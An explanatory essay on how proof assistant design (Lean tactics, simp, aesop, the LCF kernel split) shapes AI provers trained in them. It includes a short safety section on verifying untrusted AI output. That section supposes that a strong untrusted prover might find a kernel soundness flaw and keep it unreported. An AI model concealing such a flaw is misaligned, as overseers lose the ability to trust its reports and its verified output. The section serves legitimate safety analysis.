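# How proof assistant software carries human design to the AI systems trained in it

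## What an AI prover meets besides axioms and rules

A proof assistant is software in which people state mathematical claims in a formal language and write proofs that a computer can check. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Metamath. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that every inference and every step of a calculation has to rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. Mathematicians use these systems to confirm long proofs, engineers use them to verify software, and AI researchers now train models in them. An AI system that tries to find such proofs is called a prover.

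Besides working with axioms and rules, an AI prover types commands that people invented, reads goals laid out for human readers, and gets error messages in English. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) remark in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that the designers of proof assistants like Lean had human users in mind, although the user can also be an AI. Human design is any feature of this environment that people chose and the rules of logic did not force. The most obvious example is the library of definitions and theorems that people have already formalized. The subject here is the software around the library, which gets less attention.

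### One small proof, from typed text to kernel

Suppose *a* is true and *b* is true. Then "*a* and *b* and *a*" is true. In Lean, a project that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, a person or a prover could establish this by typing the following, which adapts an example from the tutorial:

```
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
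  · exact ha
  · apply And.intro
    · exact hb
    · exact ha
```

The first line states the theorem, with two propositions, `a` and `b`, and two hypotheses, `ha` and `hb`, which stand for proofs of `a` and `b`. The symbol `∧` means "and", and the word `by` marks the start of a list of commands, given in place of a finished proof.

Lean processes this text in stages. The Lean Language Reference describes them roughly in order in *Elaboration and Compilation*, though in practice they interleave. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. It reads `a ∧ b ∧ a` as `a ∧ (b ∧ a)` because Lean's designers made the symbol group to the right. Macros replace convenient notation with more basic syntax. The elaborator then turns what the user typed, with its omissions and notation, into a complete formal term. For instance, the rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof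 of their conjunction. It also needs the two propositions themselves as arguments, but the user didn't type those, so the elaborator works them out from the context.

The indented lines are tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms a goal into simpler goals, or closes it, and builds the matching piece of formal proof. After `apply And.intro`, Lean shows two goals where there was one:

```
case left
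a b : Prop
ha : a
hb : b
⊢ a

case right
a b : Prop
ha : a
hb : b
⊢ b ∧ a
```

This printed text is the goal state, which lists the statements still to be proved, each with its available hypotheses. The statement to prove follows `⊢`. Rocq's *Proof mode* describes the same arrangement but calls the parts of each goal its "conclusion" and "local context". Somebody picked the labels `left` and `right`, which, as Lean's tutorial notes, come from the parameter names in the declaration of `And.intro`. The command `exact ha` closes the first goal because `ha` is already a proof of `a`. The rest of the script splits the second goal and closes its two halves similarly. If a command fails, Lean returns a diagnostic, which is an error message or a warning.

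Lean also has automation, meaning tactics such as `simp`, `omega` and `aesop` that search or compute many steps by themselves. The single word `aesop` would finish this example.

While the goals disappear, a proof term grows behind them. The finished one is short:

```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

The proof is a function that takes two propositions and their proofs and returns a pair whose second half is also a pair. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type checking. This is done by the kernel, the small core program that decides whether a finished formal proof is valid. Working from the inside out, the kernel determines that `⟨hb, ha⟩` has type `b ∧ a` and that pairing `ha` with it gives an expression of type `a ∧ (b ∧ a)`, then accepts the proof because this type matches the theorem's statement.

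The finished proof term does not record the tactics used to build it. The tutorial gives a second, shorter script for its version of the theorem, and Lean produces exactly the same term from it. The term does not record the goal states either. The elaborator stores them in a separate table, mainly so that an editor can display them. The program that checks the proof therefore has no access to most of what a prover does and sees while finding it.

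### The LCF design

This division of labour goes back to LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), a system that Robin Milner began at Stanford in the early 1970s and rebuilt with colleagues at Edinburgh. For the Edinburgh version, the group designed a programming language, ML, with a protected data type for theorems. A program could create a value of that type only by calling the functions that implemented the inference rules. Users could therefore write any proof-finding program they liked, even a clumsy or speculative one, because any theorem it returned had to be derived using those rules.

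Lean obtains the same protection by having tactics build an explicit term and checking that term at the end. According to the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, not an incorrect proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that an arbitrarily complex program may search for the proof without enlarging the code that users must trust, because it has to express its result in the kernel's language. Other people can also write a second kernel and compare its results with the original's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

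A poor heuristic outside the kernel wastes time or misses a proof, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. Developers are therefore free to build guesses, conveniences and matters of taste into the software outside the kernel, and they have done so for fifty years.

All of this assumes that the kernel is correct, and sometimes it isn't. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports fixes for three soundness flaws that an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. Each flaw allowed a false statement to be proved, but only through deliberately constructed input.

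The kernel also reflects human choices. Lean's developers chose a logic in which any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. They accepted that, as a result, the kernel's notion of equality is not always transitive and that someone can deliberately write input on which the checker never halts. The Lean Language Reference defends the features behind this as valuable for ordinary mathematics and for automation. These are good reasons, but they concern what mathematicians and programmers want, and a different group could have picked a different sound logic.

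The kernel also does not affect whether the formal statement captures what its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates that question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. The elaborator does affect whether the statement matches the author's meaning, because it determines which formal statement a line of typed text becomes.

### How provers learn

The part of a prover that chooses the next action is its policy. Some policies choose one tactic at a time, receiving the new goal state after each, while others write a whole proof at once. Training usually starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, code and mathematics. In the first stage, imitation, developers extract steps from human-written proofs and train the model to predict the next step. Mathlib alone held 161,483 theorems when Yang and colleagues counted. In the second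 stage, reinforcement learning, the prover attempts to prove statements, the proof assistant checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a valid proof. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned in Lean this way.

In the imitation stage, a prover learns to copy human proofs. The reinforcement learning stage needs no human proof of the statement at hand, but it strengthens whatever works in the particular proof assistant, given its tactics and limits. A prover can therefore pick up a habit that no person ever demonstrated but that results from a developer's decision.

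Researchers usually report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is a valid proof. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a problem that the prover solves on 2 percent of attempts has a 48 percent chance of counting as solved at *k* = 32. A common benchmark is miniF2F, which has 488 competition and course problems stated in several proof assistants.

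### Why safety researchers care

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and some researchers want to base AI safety on this difference. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run only as code that carries a proof that it meets a specification. An untrusted AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a checker for Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would then have to trust the checker, but would not need to understand the much larger program whose proof it checks.

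Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a wider framework from a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies the system against both. Producing the proofs today takes scarce expert labour, so they suggest training an AI to do it that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They argue that such a system would know little about the outside world and so have less scope for seeking power.

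Their prover would still be trained on mathematics and computer science written in natural language. A stricter version would train only on formal material, in the hope of producing a capable prover with no knowledge of the world. Even that prover might learn something about the people who built its environment, because formal material comes embedded in software.

The safety argument also has limits. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a checked proof of safety protects a deployed system only if the verifier is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the real machine. The proof establishes none of these. The Lean flaws of 2026 bear on the soundness of the verifier. An AI helped find them, and a strong untrusted prover could find the next one and not report it. That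 favours a very small checker, but it does not weaken the case for separating search from checking.

### Four routes from the software to the prover

Human design can reach a prover through its actions, its observations, its rewards, and any source code in its pretraining data.

The actions are the commands the prover may type. The example used `apply` and `exact`, which belong to a set of commands that Lean's developers and users keep extending. Logic requires some way to introduce a conjunction, but not a command that works backward from the conclusion or one that carries out a hundred steps at once.

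The prover's observations are the goal state, including its layout, hypothesis names and case labels such as `left` and `right`, and the diagnostics the proof assistant returns when something fails. A policy that writes whole proofs may see only the theorem statement and perhaps an error, while one that works tactic by tactic receives a new goal state at every step.

Rewards come from the harness, the software that passes a model's output to the proof assistant, applies limits, and returns observations to the model. The kernel only accepts or rejects a finished term. People decide how long an attempt may run, which shortcuts to forbid, and whether a valid proof that arrives too late earns a reward.

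The last route is source code. Lean's developers wrote most of Lean in Lean, and the Lean Language Reference lists the elaborator and the tactic system among those parts. A model trained on public Lean code may therefore have encountered the implementation of the tactics it later uses, along with the developers' comments. A prover that starts from random weights and is trained only on goals and proofs does not encounter this code.

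### Shaping and informing

One question about each of these features is whether it *shapes* the prover, meaning that it changes what the prover learns to do. Researchers can test this by replacing the feature with an alternative that keeps the same theorems provable, retraining the prover, and comparing the two policies.

The other question is whether the choice *informs*, meaning that a capable observer could infer facts about people or machines from it. A feature *D* informs when it is more likely under one hypothesis about its makers than under another, that is, when P(*D* | *H*₁) differs from P(*D* | *H*₂). A given prover may not make the inference, since it is rewarded only for proofs.

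How much a design choice shapes a prover can differ from how much it reveals about people. A strict time limit probably shapes a prover considerably, because it favours tactics that finish fast, but it reveals little about people beyond their impatience or their budget. The labels `left` and `right` can hardly shape a prover much, since random strings would serve it nearly as well, but they are weak evidence that the people who chose them write formulas along a horizontal line. English error messages plausibly both shape a prover and reveal something about people.

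What a prover can learn from a feature also depends on what it has already learned. A model that has read much of the internet learns nothing new from the word `left`, but for a prover trained only on formal material, that word might be among the few pieces of evidence it ever gets about its makers.

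## Tactic languages and the human habit of working backwards

In the small Lean proof above, `apply And.intro` replaced the statement to be proved with two easier ones. Working back from the goal like this is called backward proof. Forward proof starts from axioms and known facts and applies rules until it reaches the goal. A kernel accepts a finished proof whichever way somebody found it, so the designers of tactic languages could choose the direction, and they made most tactics run backwards.

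Robin Milner designed the first version of LCF to work backwards from a goal. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) connects this design to goal-directed reasoning, which was influential in AI research when Milner built LCF. Milner had already written a fully automatic prover and found that it could do very little of interest. He later said that he was always more interested in "amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence, and his new system let a person decide how to split each goal. Working backwards helps machines as well as people, because endless consequences follow from any set of axioms and a goal helps the searcher ignore most of them.

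### A tactic is a function

Milner's Stanford system had a fixed list of commands and stored every proof in a computer with about 1 MB of memory. For its Edinburgh successor, he wanted users to write their own commands and the system to stop storing proofs. He therefore defined a tactic as a function:

```
tactic     = goal → (list of goals) × validation
validation = (list of theorems) → theorem
```

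A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a validation, a procedure that turns theorems settling the subgoals into a theorem settling the original goal. An empty list means the tactic has solved the goal. Tactics are partial functions. An induction tactic, for example, has nothing sensible to return for a goal that induction doesn't fit, so it fails, and the program can try something else.

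*How ML Evolved* (Milner, 1982) explains why the justification has to be a function. Take the tactic that replaces "for all *x*, *B*(*x*)" with "*B*(*x*)" for an arbitrary *x*. Its justification is the rule that somebody who has proved *B*(*x*) without assuming anything about *x* may conclude that it holds for every *x*. The implication "*B*(*x*) implies that for all *x*, *B*(*x*)" can't replace this rule because it isn't a theorem, since 4 is even but not every number is. The rule is a function because it takes theorems as input and returns a theorem. Lean's tactics fill in a proof term instead of returning a validation, but the term serves the same purpose.

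An example from Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, shows both parts at work. For natural numbers, if *n* ≤ *m* then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. In current Lean, a proof by induction on *k* could look like this:

```
example (n m k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
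```

The `induction` tactic produces two subgoals:

- *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0
- *n* + (*k* + 1) ≤ *m* + (*k* + 1), given the hypothesis *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*

The hypothesis `h` proves the case of zero, since *n* + 0 is *n* by definition. The script proves the other subgoal from the induction hypothesis `ih`, using the library theorem that adding one to both sides preserves ≤. The justification is the induction principle, which combines the two proofs into a proof for every *k*.

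The only real idea here is to use induction on *k*, which has to come first. The induction works smoothly partly because Lean's developers defined addition by recursion on its second argument.

### Building strategies from tactics

Since tactics are ordinary values in a programming language, users can combine them with other functions, which Milner called tacticals. `T1 THEN T2` runs `T1` and then runs `T2` on every subgoal that results. `T1 ORELSE T2` runs `T2` only if `T1` fails, and `REPEAT T` keeps applying `T` until it fails. Suppose `split` breaks a conjunction in two and `assumption` closes a goal that matches a hypothesis. Then this one line proves any conjunction, however deeply nested, whose parts are all among the hypotheses:

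```
REPEAT (assumption ORELSE split)
```

Developers of later systems kept these operators but changed how the underlying tactics work. In Isabelle's *Pure/tactical.ML*, a tactic maps a proof state to a sequence of possible next states. An empty sequence means failure, and if there are several states, Isabelle can backtrack to another when one doesn't lead to a proof. An old manual page for Coq, *Tacticals*, lists `Orelse`, `Repeat` and a semicolon that serves as `THEN`.

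### What different languages assume about their users

Tactic languages differ most in how they expect people to write. Suppose *A* implies *B* and *B* implies *C*, and the task is to show that *A* implies *C*. Here is a backward proof in Lean, then a forward one, then a proof in LeanSSR, which Gladshtein, Pîrlea and Sergey (2024), in *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User*, built on top of Lean:

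```
-- backward
intro f g a
apply g
apply f
exact a

-- forward
intro f g a
have b : B := f a
exact g b

-- LeanSSR
sby move=> f g /f/g
```

`apply g` changes the goal from *C* to *B*. *B* appears in the forward script but not in the backward one, so a reader of the backward script has to work it out or run Lean.

Ltac, the traditional tactic language of Rocq, lets users match patterns in the goal and its hypotheses. For example, a user can write a tactic that takes apart any hypothesis that is a conjunction. This suits people who recognise a familiar shape and apply a rule of thumb.

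SSReflect came out of the effort to check the four colour theorem in Coq, which involved a very large number of cases. According to Gladshtein and colleagues, most of the burden of writing a script is naming hypotheses and moving them about. SSReflect therefore treats the goal as a stack, with short symbols for moving, swapping or copying the top item, and proves small facts by computation where it can. It best suits experts who can keep the stack in mind, and newcomers often complain that they can't follow the scripts.

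*Isabelle CADE 25 history* (2015) dates Isar to 1999 and credits it to Makarius Wenzel. Isar is meant to be read. The writer states intermediate facts with `have` and the conclusion with `show`, more or less as in a textbook. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel call it "highly readable" in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*. Gladshtein and colleagues note that people trained in pure mathematics often prefer this forward style. Working backwards is therefore probably more a habit of searching for proofs than of writing them up.

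Lean 4 lets users define new syntax and new tactics in Lean itself, on the assumption that different groups will want different styles. LeanSSR needed no change to Lean, whereas the original SSReflect is a plugin written in another programming language. The commands available to an AI prover therefore depend on which files somebody has loaded.

### Tactics as an action space

When a policy picks tactics, the tactic language defines its possible moves. Many provers write each tactic as free text, so they can use any command with any argument, including an intermediate statement of their own, but this makes the set of moves infinite. Lample and colleagues point out that a prover must therefore sample its moves from a language model, and if every sampled tactic fails, it learns nothing about where to look next. Randomly generated text is almost never a valid tactic, so developers usually begin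 with imitation, and the prover picks up human habits before it receives its first reward.

The alternative is to have the prover choose each step from a finite list. DeepHOL, a prover for the proof assistant HOL Light, uses a classifier that chooses from a restricted set of tactics and arguments. Peano, a minimal system discussed later, has a finite set of actions at every step. A prover can explore such a list at random, but it can't take a step that the designers left out.

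The choice of tactics also affects which theorems are easy to prove. If a policy picks a suitable tactic 30 percent of the time at each step, and only one route leads to a proof, it finds a one-step proof in 30 percent of attempts and a five-step proof in about 0.24 percent. Lean's `ring`, `norm_num` and `linarith` each handle a kind of routine algebra or arithmetic in one step. Metamath has no such automation, so its proofs are longer. These tactics help much less when a proof depends on an unusual example or an auxiliary lemma, because no tactic supplies the idea.

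Splitting a goal has a drawback, since the prover must prove every part. The search algorithm of Lample and colleagues multiplies the estimated chances of proving each subgoal, so two subgoals with an 80 percent chance each give 64 percent for the pair. Other things being equal, the algorithm ranks a tactic that finishes the goal outright above one that splits it.

### Laurent and Platzer's objection

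Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, argue that tactics are poorly suited to learning how to discover proofs, because people designed them for concisely writing down insights they had already had. For instance, proving that a number with some property exists often requires naming the number at the start, though it would be easier to find later in the search. People discover proofs by trial and error, by sketching, and by abduction, which means working out what missing assumption would make a failed step succeed. Standard tactics capture little of this, so Laurent and Platzer conclude that a prover can hardly be expected to learn these methods just by interacting with a proof assistant.

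The claim that a prover must name things early is overstated, since Lean lets it leave a hole in a proof and fill it in later. But subgoals that share a hole depend on each other, so the prover can't solve them separately.

Their alternative reverses who is in charge. An expert writes a search strategy as a program with gaps, marked by an operator called `choose`, and a neural network makes the choice at each gap. They tried this on loop invariants, which are statements that are true before a loop starts, stay true after each pass and, once the loop ends, imply what the programmer wants to prove. In their example, *x* starts at 1 or more and *y* starts at 0. While *y* is below 1000, each pass adds *y* to *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. The programmer wants to prove that *x* ≥ *y* at the end.

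The strategy first tries the final claim, *x* ≥ *y*, as the invariant. For the claim to hold after another pass through the loop, *x* + *y* ≥ *y* + 1 must be true. This doesn't follow from *x* ≥ *y* but would follow from *x* ≥ 1, so the strategy tries to show that *x* ≥ 1 always holds. That requires *y* ≥ 0, which the loop preserves. The invariant is all three statements together. A separate procedure, `abduct`, proposes the missing assumptions, often many at once, and the network learns which to pursue.

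The network trained without human proofs or problems, using the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. A second network learned to generate practice problems by filling the gaps in another expert-written program. The rewards favoured short invariants because Laurent and Platzer consider short proofs easier to check, interpret and generalise.

On Code2Inv, a benchmark of small C programs with one loop each, the strategy solved every problem within seconds using ordinary tree search and no trained network. This surprised the researchers, who then tested the network without search or backtracking. Random choices solved 18.4 percent of the problems. A network trained on problems from an untrained generator solved 39.7 percent, and one trained on problems from a trained generator solved 61.5 percent.

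Training clearly helped, but a page of human pseudocode was enough to solve the whole benchmark. The method therefore gives the environment more human knowledge of how to search than tactics do. The experiment also had no tactic-based prover for comparison, so it shows that the alternative works on small loops but doesn't show that tactics would have failed.

### Models that reason before they write

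In 2022, a typical neural prover went straight from a goal to a tactic. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, where they can guess, sketch and backtrack without using tactics. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, combined three such models from OpenAI with an automatic solver and reported success on all 133 Code2Inv problems, averaging 1.0 to 1.4 proposals per problem. The exact total deserves some caution, because Laurent and Platzer excluded incorrect problems from the benchmark and were left with 124.

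In *Oracular Programming*, Laurent and Platzer (2025) compare their own approach with a reasoning model. OpenAI's o3, in a simple loop of proposals and feedback, solved all 124 problems at an average cost of 1.90 cents each. An abduction strategy that made many calls to the much smaller GPT-4o mini also solved all 124, at only 0.12 cents each. The reasoning model therefore didn't need anyone to program the search, but its prompt did include advice on using abduction to find missing invariants.

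These programs are easy, and models do less well on harder ones. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 866 longer programs from a software verification competition. The best, GPT-5.2, proposed 710 invariants that a conventional verifier confirmed. But these invariants let the verifier solve only one program it couldn't solve alone when the limit was 500 seconds per program, and 21 when the limit was 60 seconds. Newer models may do better. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct invariants for all 110 programs in its own test set, including some with arrays and nested loops.

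None of these systems had to express its reasoning in tactics, and some researchers avoid tactics on purpose. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, have a model explain in English why its invariant should work, translate the key steps into simple logical claims, and check each claim separately. In one case, the model had assumed that a counter greater than *m* must equal *m* + 1. After being told of this mistake, it added the missing bound. Their system solved 445 of 460 C programs. They decided against Coq or Isabelle scripts because these differ too much from the model's reasoning and often fail over details such as a misapplied theorem. Laurent and Platzer made a similar complaint four years earlier.

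Lean allows some sketching. A script can state intermediate facts with `have` and postpone their proofs with the placeholder `sorry`. Laurent and Platzer's 2025 paper describes a Lean prover that sketches a proof and then works on the resulting goals one by one. It solved 57 percent of the miniF2F test problems, and 60 percent after it collected examples and advice from its earlier searches.

Tactic languages don't record how people discover proofs, but that no longer means a prover can't learn to discover them. AlphaProof made substantial progress through reinforcement learning in Lean after starting from human proofs, and a reasoning model can explore in English, using habits it learned from human text. The objection is strongest for a prover trained only on formal material. Such a prover can't reason in English, and anyone who gives it a search strategy like Laurent and Platzer's also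 gives it a human account of how to look for proofs.

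## Simplification and proof search: simp and aesop

Lean's automation also contains search strategies that people wrote, which a prover can run by typing a single word. `simp` simplifies a goal by replacing parts of it with equal ones. `aesop` tries one rule after another until it finds a proof or runs out of options. Both accept goals of any kind, unlike specialised solvers such as `omega`, which only does arithmetic.

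### How simp rewrites a goal

`simp` gets most of its rules from theorems that state an equation. Once someone tags such a theorem with `@[simp]`, `simp` replaces the left side of the equation with the right side wherever it can. It doesn't do the reverse, so the Lean Language Reference's *Simp sets* warns users not to treat the equals sign as symmetric here.

Take the goal (*a* + 0) * 1 = *a*, where *a* is a real number. `simp` deals with the innermost parts first and works outwards:

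```
a + 0   becomes  a      by add_zero:  x + 0 = x
a * 1   becomes  a      by mul_one:   x * 1 = x
a = a   becomes  True   by eq_self:   (x = x) = True
```

Once the goal has turned into `True`, Lean closes it.

Some equations hold only under a condition. For example, the larger of *a* and *b* is *a* only if *b* ≤ *a*. `simp` must prove the condition before it can use such an equation, and it tries to do so by simplifying the condition. In an example from *Simp*, a Lean community guide for users, `simp` has only the rule about the larger of two numbers. It can't prove that the larger of 1 and 0 is 1, because it has no way to show that 0 ≤ 1. The proof works if the user tells `simp` to call another tactic, `decide`, on such conditions.

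When several rules match the same expression, `simp` uses the one with the highest priority, a number that people can set. If priorities are equal, it uses the most recent rule.

`simp` can also unfold a definition, replacing a name with what it stands for. It uses small programs called simplification procedures for rewrites that are awkward to state as equations (Lean Language Reference, *Rewrite Rules*). One such program can add any two numerals, so nobody has to supply separate equations for 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.

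`simp` makes repeated passes over the goal until no rule applies. By default, according to *Configuring Simplification* in the Lean Language Reference, it visits at most 100,000 subexpressions, and if proving a side condition raises further conditions, it follows them only two levels deep. `simp` fails if it changes nothing. If it changes the goal without proving it, the prover has to continue from the new goal.

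### Who decides what is simpler

Logic doesn't give an equation a direction. The choice is easy for *x* + 0 = *x*, since one side is shorter, but many rules make a goal longer:

- The real part of *z* + *w* becomes the real part of *z* plus the real part of *w*.
- *a* * *b* = 0 becomes "*a* = 0 or *b* = 0".
- (*w*, *x*) = (*y*, *z*) becomes "*w* = *y* and *x* = *z*".

Mathematicians consider these results simpler because they turn a question about a complicated object into questions about more basic ones. For instance, the first rule turns addition of complex numbers into addition of real numbers, which the library already has many theorems about.

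If *n* is a natural number, then *n* ≠ 0, 0 ≠ *n*, *n* > 0, 0 < *n*, 1 ≤ *n* and *n* ≥ 1 are equivalent. `simp` compares expressions almost letter by letter, so a rule that requires one of these forms may not apply when given another. According to the Lean community, mathlib contributors therefore settled on 0 < *n* and try to state theorems that way. This choice is a convention, and another form would have worked too if everyone had used it consistently.

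An expression's simp normal form is the form it has when no more rules apply. The Lean Language Reference's *Simp Normal Forms* advises library designers to choose one such form for each concept. It also warns that the result can depend on the order in which `simp` applies the rules. Suppose somebody tags the equation *f*(*g*(0)) = 0 as a `simp` rule, but another rule simplifies *g*(0). Because `simp` works from the inside out, it rewrites *g*(0) first, and the rule about *f* never applies. Mathlib has an automatic check for such rules.

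A rule that points the wrong way can do more damage. The Lean community gives the example 1 = 1 * 1⁻¹, which is true but would make `simp` run forever, because the right side contains the left side:

```
1
1 * 1⁻¹
(1 * 1⁻¹) * (1 * 1⁻¹)⁻¹
...
```

Two rules can also loop together. Dillies (2024) tagged both `foo = bar` and `bar = foo` in *Detecting which lemmas make simp loop*, and `simp` failed with a maximum recursion depth error. Lean can warn about looping rules, but a person still has to decide which rule to remove.

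### The engine and the library

The program that does the rewriting is part of Lean, but most of the mathematical preferences described above come from a library, Mathlib, which had over ten thousand tagged theorems when the Lean community wrote its guide. Without any rules, `simp` can still perform a few built-in steps, such as applying a function to its argument or taking the first part of a pair. Someone could keep the program, with its inside-out order and its limits, and completely change what counts as simpler by giving it different rules.

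A prover that uses `simp` therefore relies on thousands of human decisions that the command doesn't display. The variant `simp?` reveals some of them by listing the rules it used. The decisions also shape the goals that `simp` returns, which are in the forms that mathlib's contributors prefer. Many of the library's theorems are stated in the same forms, so they fit those goals well.

Provers can also pick up habits that have more to do with maintaining a library than with proving theorems. The Lean community advises against using plain `simp` in the middle of a proof. If someone later adds or removes a `simp` tag, `simp` may produce a different goal, and the next step may fail. It's safer to use `simp` to finish a goal, or to write `simp only` with a fixed list of rules. A model that imitates mathlib's proofs will probably learn to follow the same advice, even though it has no old proofs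 to maintain.

### How aesop searches

The name "aesop" stands for Automated Extensible Search for Obvious Proofs. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) describes a tool meant to save people from proving things that are "entirely obvious to the human eye", such as that [*z*, *y*, *x*] is a rearrangement of [*x*, *y*, *z*]. Users supply the rules, which can be any Lean tactics, and sort them into three groups.

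Normalisation rules, which include `simp`, tidy up the goal before `aesop` tries any other rules. Each must either prove the goal or replace it with a single new goal. `aesop` tries them in a fixed order, restarting from the first after each success, until none applies.

`aesop` next tries the safe rules, which should never turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Splitting "*P* and *Q*" into two goals is usually safe, because if the whole is provable, so are both parts. After using a safe rule, `aesop` doesn't return to the old goal.

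If no safe rule works, `aesop` tries the unsafe rules, which can lead to a dead end. For example, an unsafe rule might try to prove "*P* or *Q*" by proving *P* when only *Q* is provable. `aesop` keeps the old goal so that it can try something else later. A person gives each unsafe rule a percentage, a rough guess at how likely the rule is to lead to a proof.

Limperg (2024), in *Aesop*, a guest lecture, shows a basic search for a proof that *A* implies that *C* implies "*A* and (*B* or *C*)". `simp` could finish this goal by itself, so the example leaves it out:

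```
A → C → A ∧ (B ∨ C)
└─ assume A and C
   └─ A ∧ (B ∨ C)
      └─ split the "and"
         ├─ A            proved: it is a hypothesis
         └─ B ∨ C
            ├─ choose left:   B   stuck
            └─ choose right:  C   proved: it is a hypothesis
```

A goal is proved if any one of the rules below it succeeds, so it doesn't matter that choosing the left side failed. A rule succeeds only if all of its subgoals are proved, so splitting the "and" works only when both *A* and "*B* or *C*" have proofs. Computer scientists call a tree with this structure an AND/OR tree.

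### How aesop chooses the next goal

`aesop` always works on the unsolved goal with the highest priority. The original goal starts at 100 percent. Limperg and From give this formula for every later goal:

```
priority of a subgoal = priority of its parent × success percentage of the rule
```

Safe rules count as 100 percent, so they leave the priority unchanged. Suppose the original goal *G* has two unsafe rules, one with 90 percent and one with 60 percent.

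1. `aesop` applies the 90 percent rule to *G* and gets a goal *H* with a priority of 0.9.
2. *G* still has a priority of 1, so `aesop` applies the 60 percent rule as well and gets a goal *K* with a priority of 0.6.
3. No rules are left for *G*, so `aesop` turns to *H*. The only rule for *H* has 50 percent and produces a goal *L* with a priority of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
4. *K* now ranks above *L*, so `aesop` works on *K* next, even if *L* is one step away from a proof.

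If the percentages were accurate and independent, 0.45 would be the chance that both rules were good choices, but in practice the percentages are guesses. Limperg and From found it sufficient to pick from 1, 25, 50, 75 and 99 percent when the right number wasn't obvious. Their default rules give 50 percent to each side of an "or" and 75 percent to applying a hypothesis that fits the goal, since this is usually a good idea. Multiplying the percentages also puts long proofs at a disadvantage. After seven steps at 90 percent, a goal has a priority of about 0.48, which is lower than the 0.5 it would have after one step at 50 percent.

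Splitting a goal carries no penalty here, unlike in the algorithm of Lample and colleagues, because every subgoal gets the same priority however many there are.

Limperg and From could have calculated the percentages from existing proofs. They thought this might improve `aesop` overall but would probably also break some old proofs, which would be a nuisance for their maintainers. They also decided against ranking goals by features such as size, because users can't easily predict or change such rankings. So `aesop` may search less effectively than it could because its designers wanted people to understand what it was doing.

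In a test on 173 simple theorems about lists, `aesop` proved 63 percent by itself and 94 percent when a person first set up induction where a theorem needed it, a step `aesop` leaves to the user by design. Of the ten theorems it still couldn't prove, four required it to find a suitable object, such as two lists that join around a given element. For 48 of the theorems it did prove, someone had to add rules for that particular proof.

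### Explicit and hidden search trees

Isabelle has had a similar tactic, `auto`, for much longer. It also combines simplification with safe and unsafe rules, but it searches depth-first, following one approach as far as it can before trying another. According to Limperg and From, even experienced users don't know exactly how `auto` works and often add and remove rules until it succeeds.

One reason is that `auto` doesn't build a search tree that anyone can inspect. Kappelmann (2025) points out that it searches by recursion, calling itself on new goals and returning when an attempt fails. The record of the failed attempt disappears with the call, so an AI prover may get only a failure message. `aesop` stores its tree as data that other Lean programs can examine. People can use such a tree to find loops or missing rules, and Kappelmann suggests that developers could train AI provers on it to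 search better or to spot promising paths in failed searches.

The order of search also matters when subgoals share a hole. A rule for proving *x* ≤ *z* might produce the goals *x* ≤ ?*y* and ?*y* ≤ *z*, where ?*y* is a number to be decided later. A hypothesis *x* ≤ *a* would prove the first goal and turn the second into *a* ≤ *z*. A depth-first search can undo this choice if *a* ≤ *z* turns out to be unprovable. `aesop` jumps between branches, so it may have to consider several values of ?*y* at once. It copies the second goal for each value and may repeat the same work on every copy.

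Kappelmann's own system, Zippy, is a framework for building explicit searches in Isabelle. Tools like `aesop` store a fixed set of data about each goal and rule, so anyone who wants to add more has to change the source code. Zippy lets developers choose what each part of the search tree contains and the order in which to explore it. Kappelmann shows how to build an `aesop`-style search with it.

### Lean Copilot: adding a language model

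A person usually sets `aesop`'s percentages once, and they don't change with the goal. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) adds a language model that reads each goal and suggests tactics. Its `search_proof` tool adds these suggestions to `aesop`'s rules and uses the model's confidence to guide the search, but keeps `aesop`'s search tree.

They tested it on 168 theorems from a Lean textbook, with proofs that averaged 5.85 tactics. In another test, they entered the textbook's proof one tactic at a time and let each tool try to finish it after every step:

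| Tool | Theorems proved without help | Average tactics a person had to enter |
|---|---|---|
| `aesop` alone | 24.4% | 3.86 |
| One tactic suggested by the model | 45.2% | 3.10 |
| `search_proof` | 63.7% | 2.08 |

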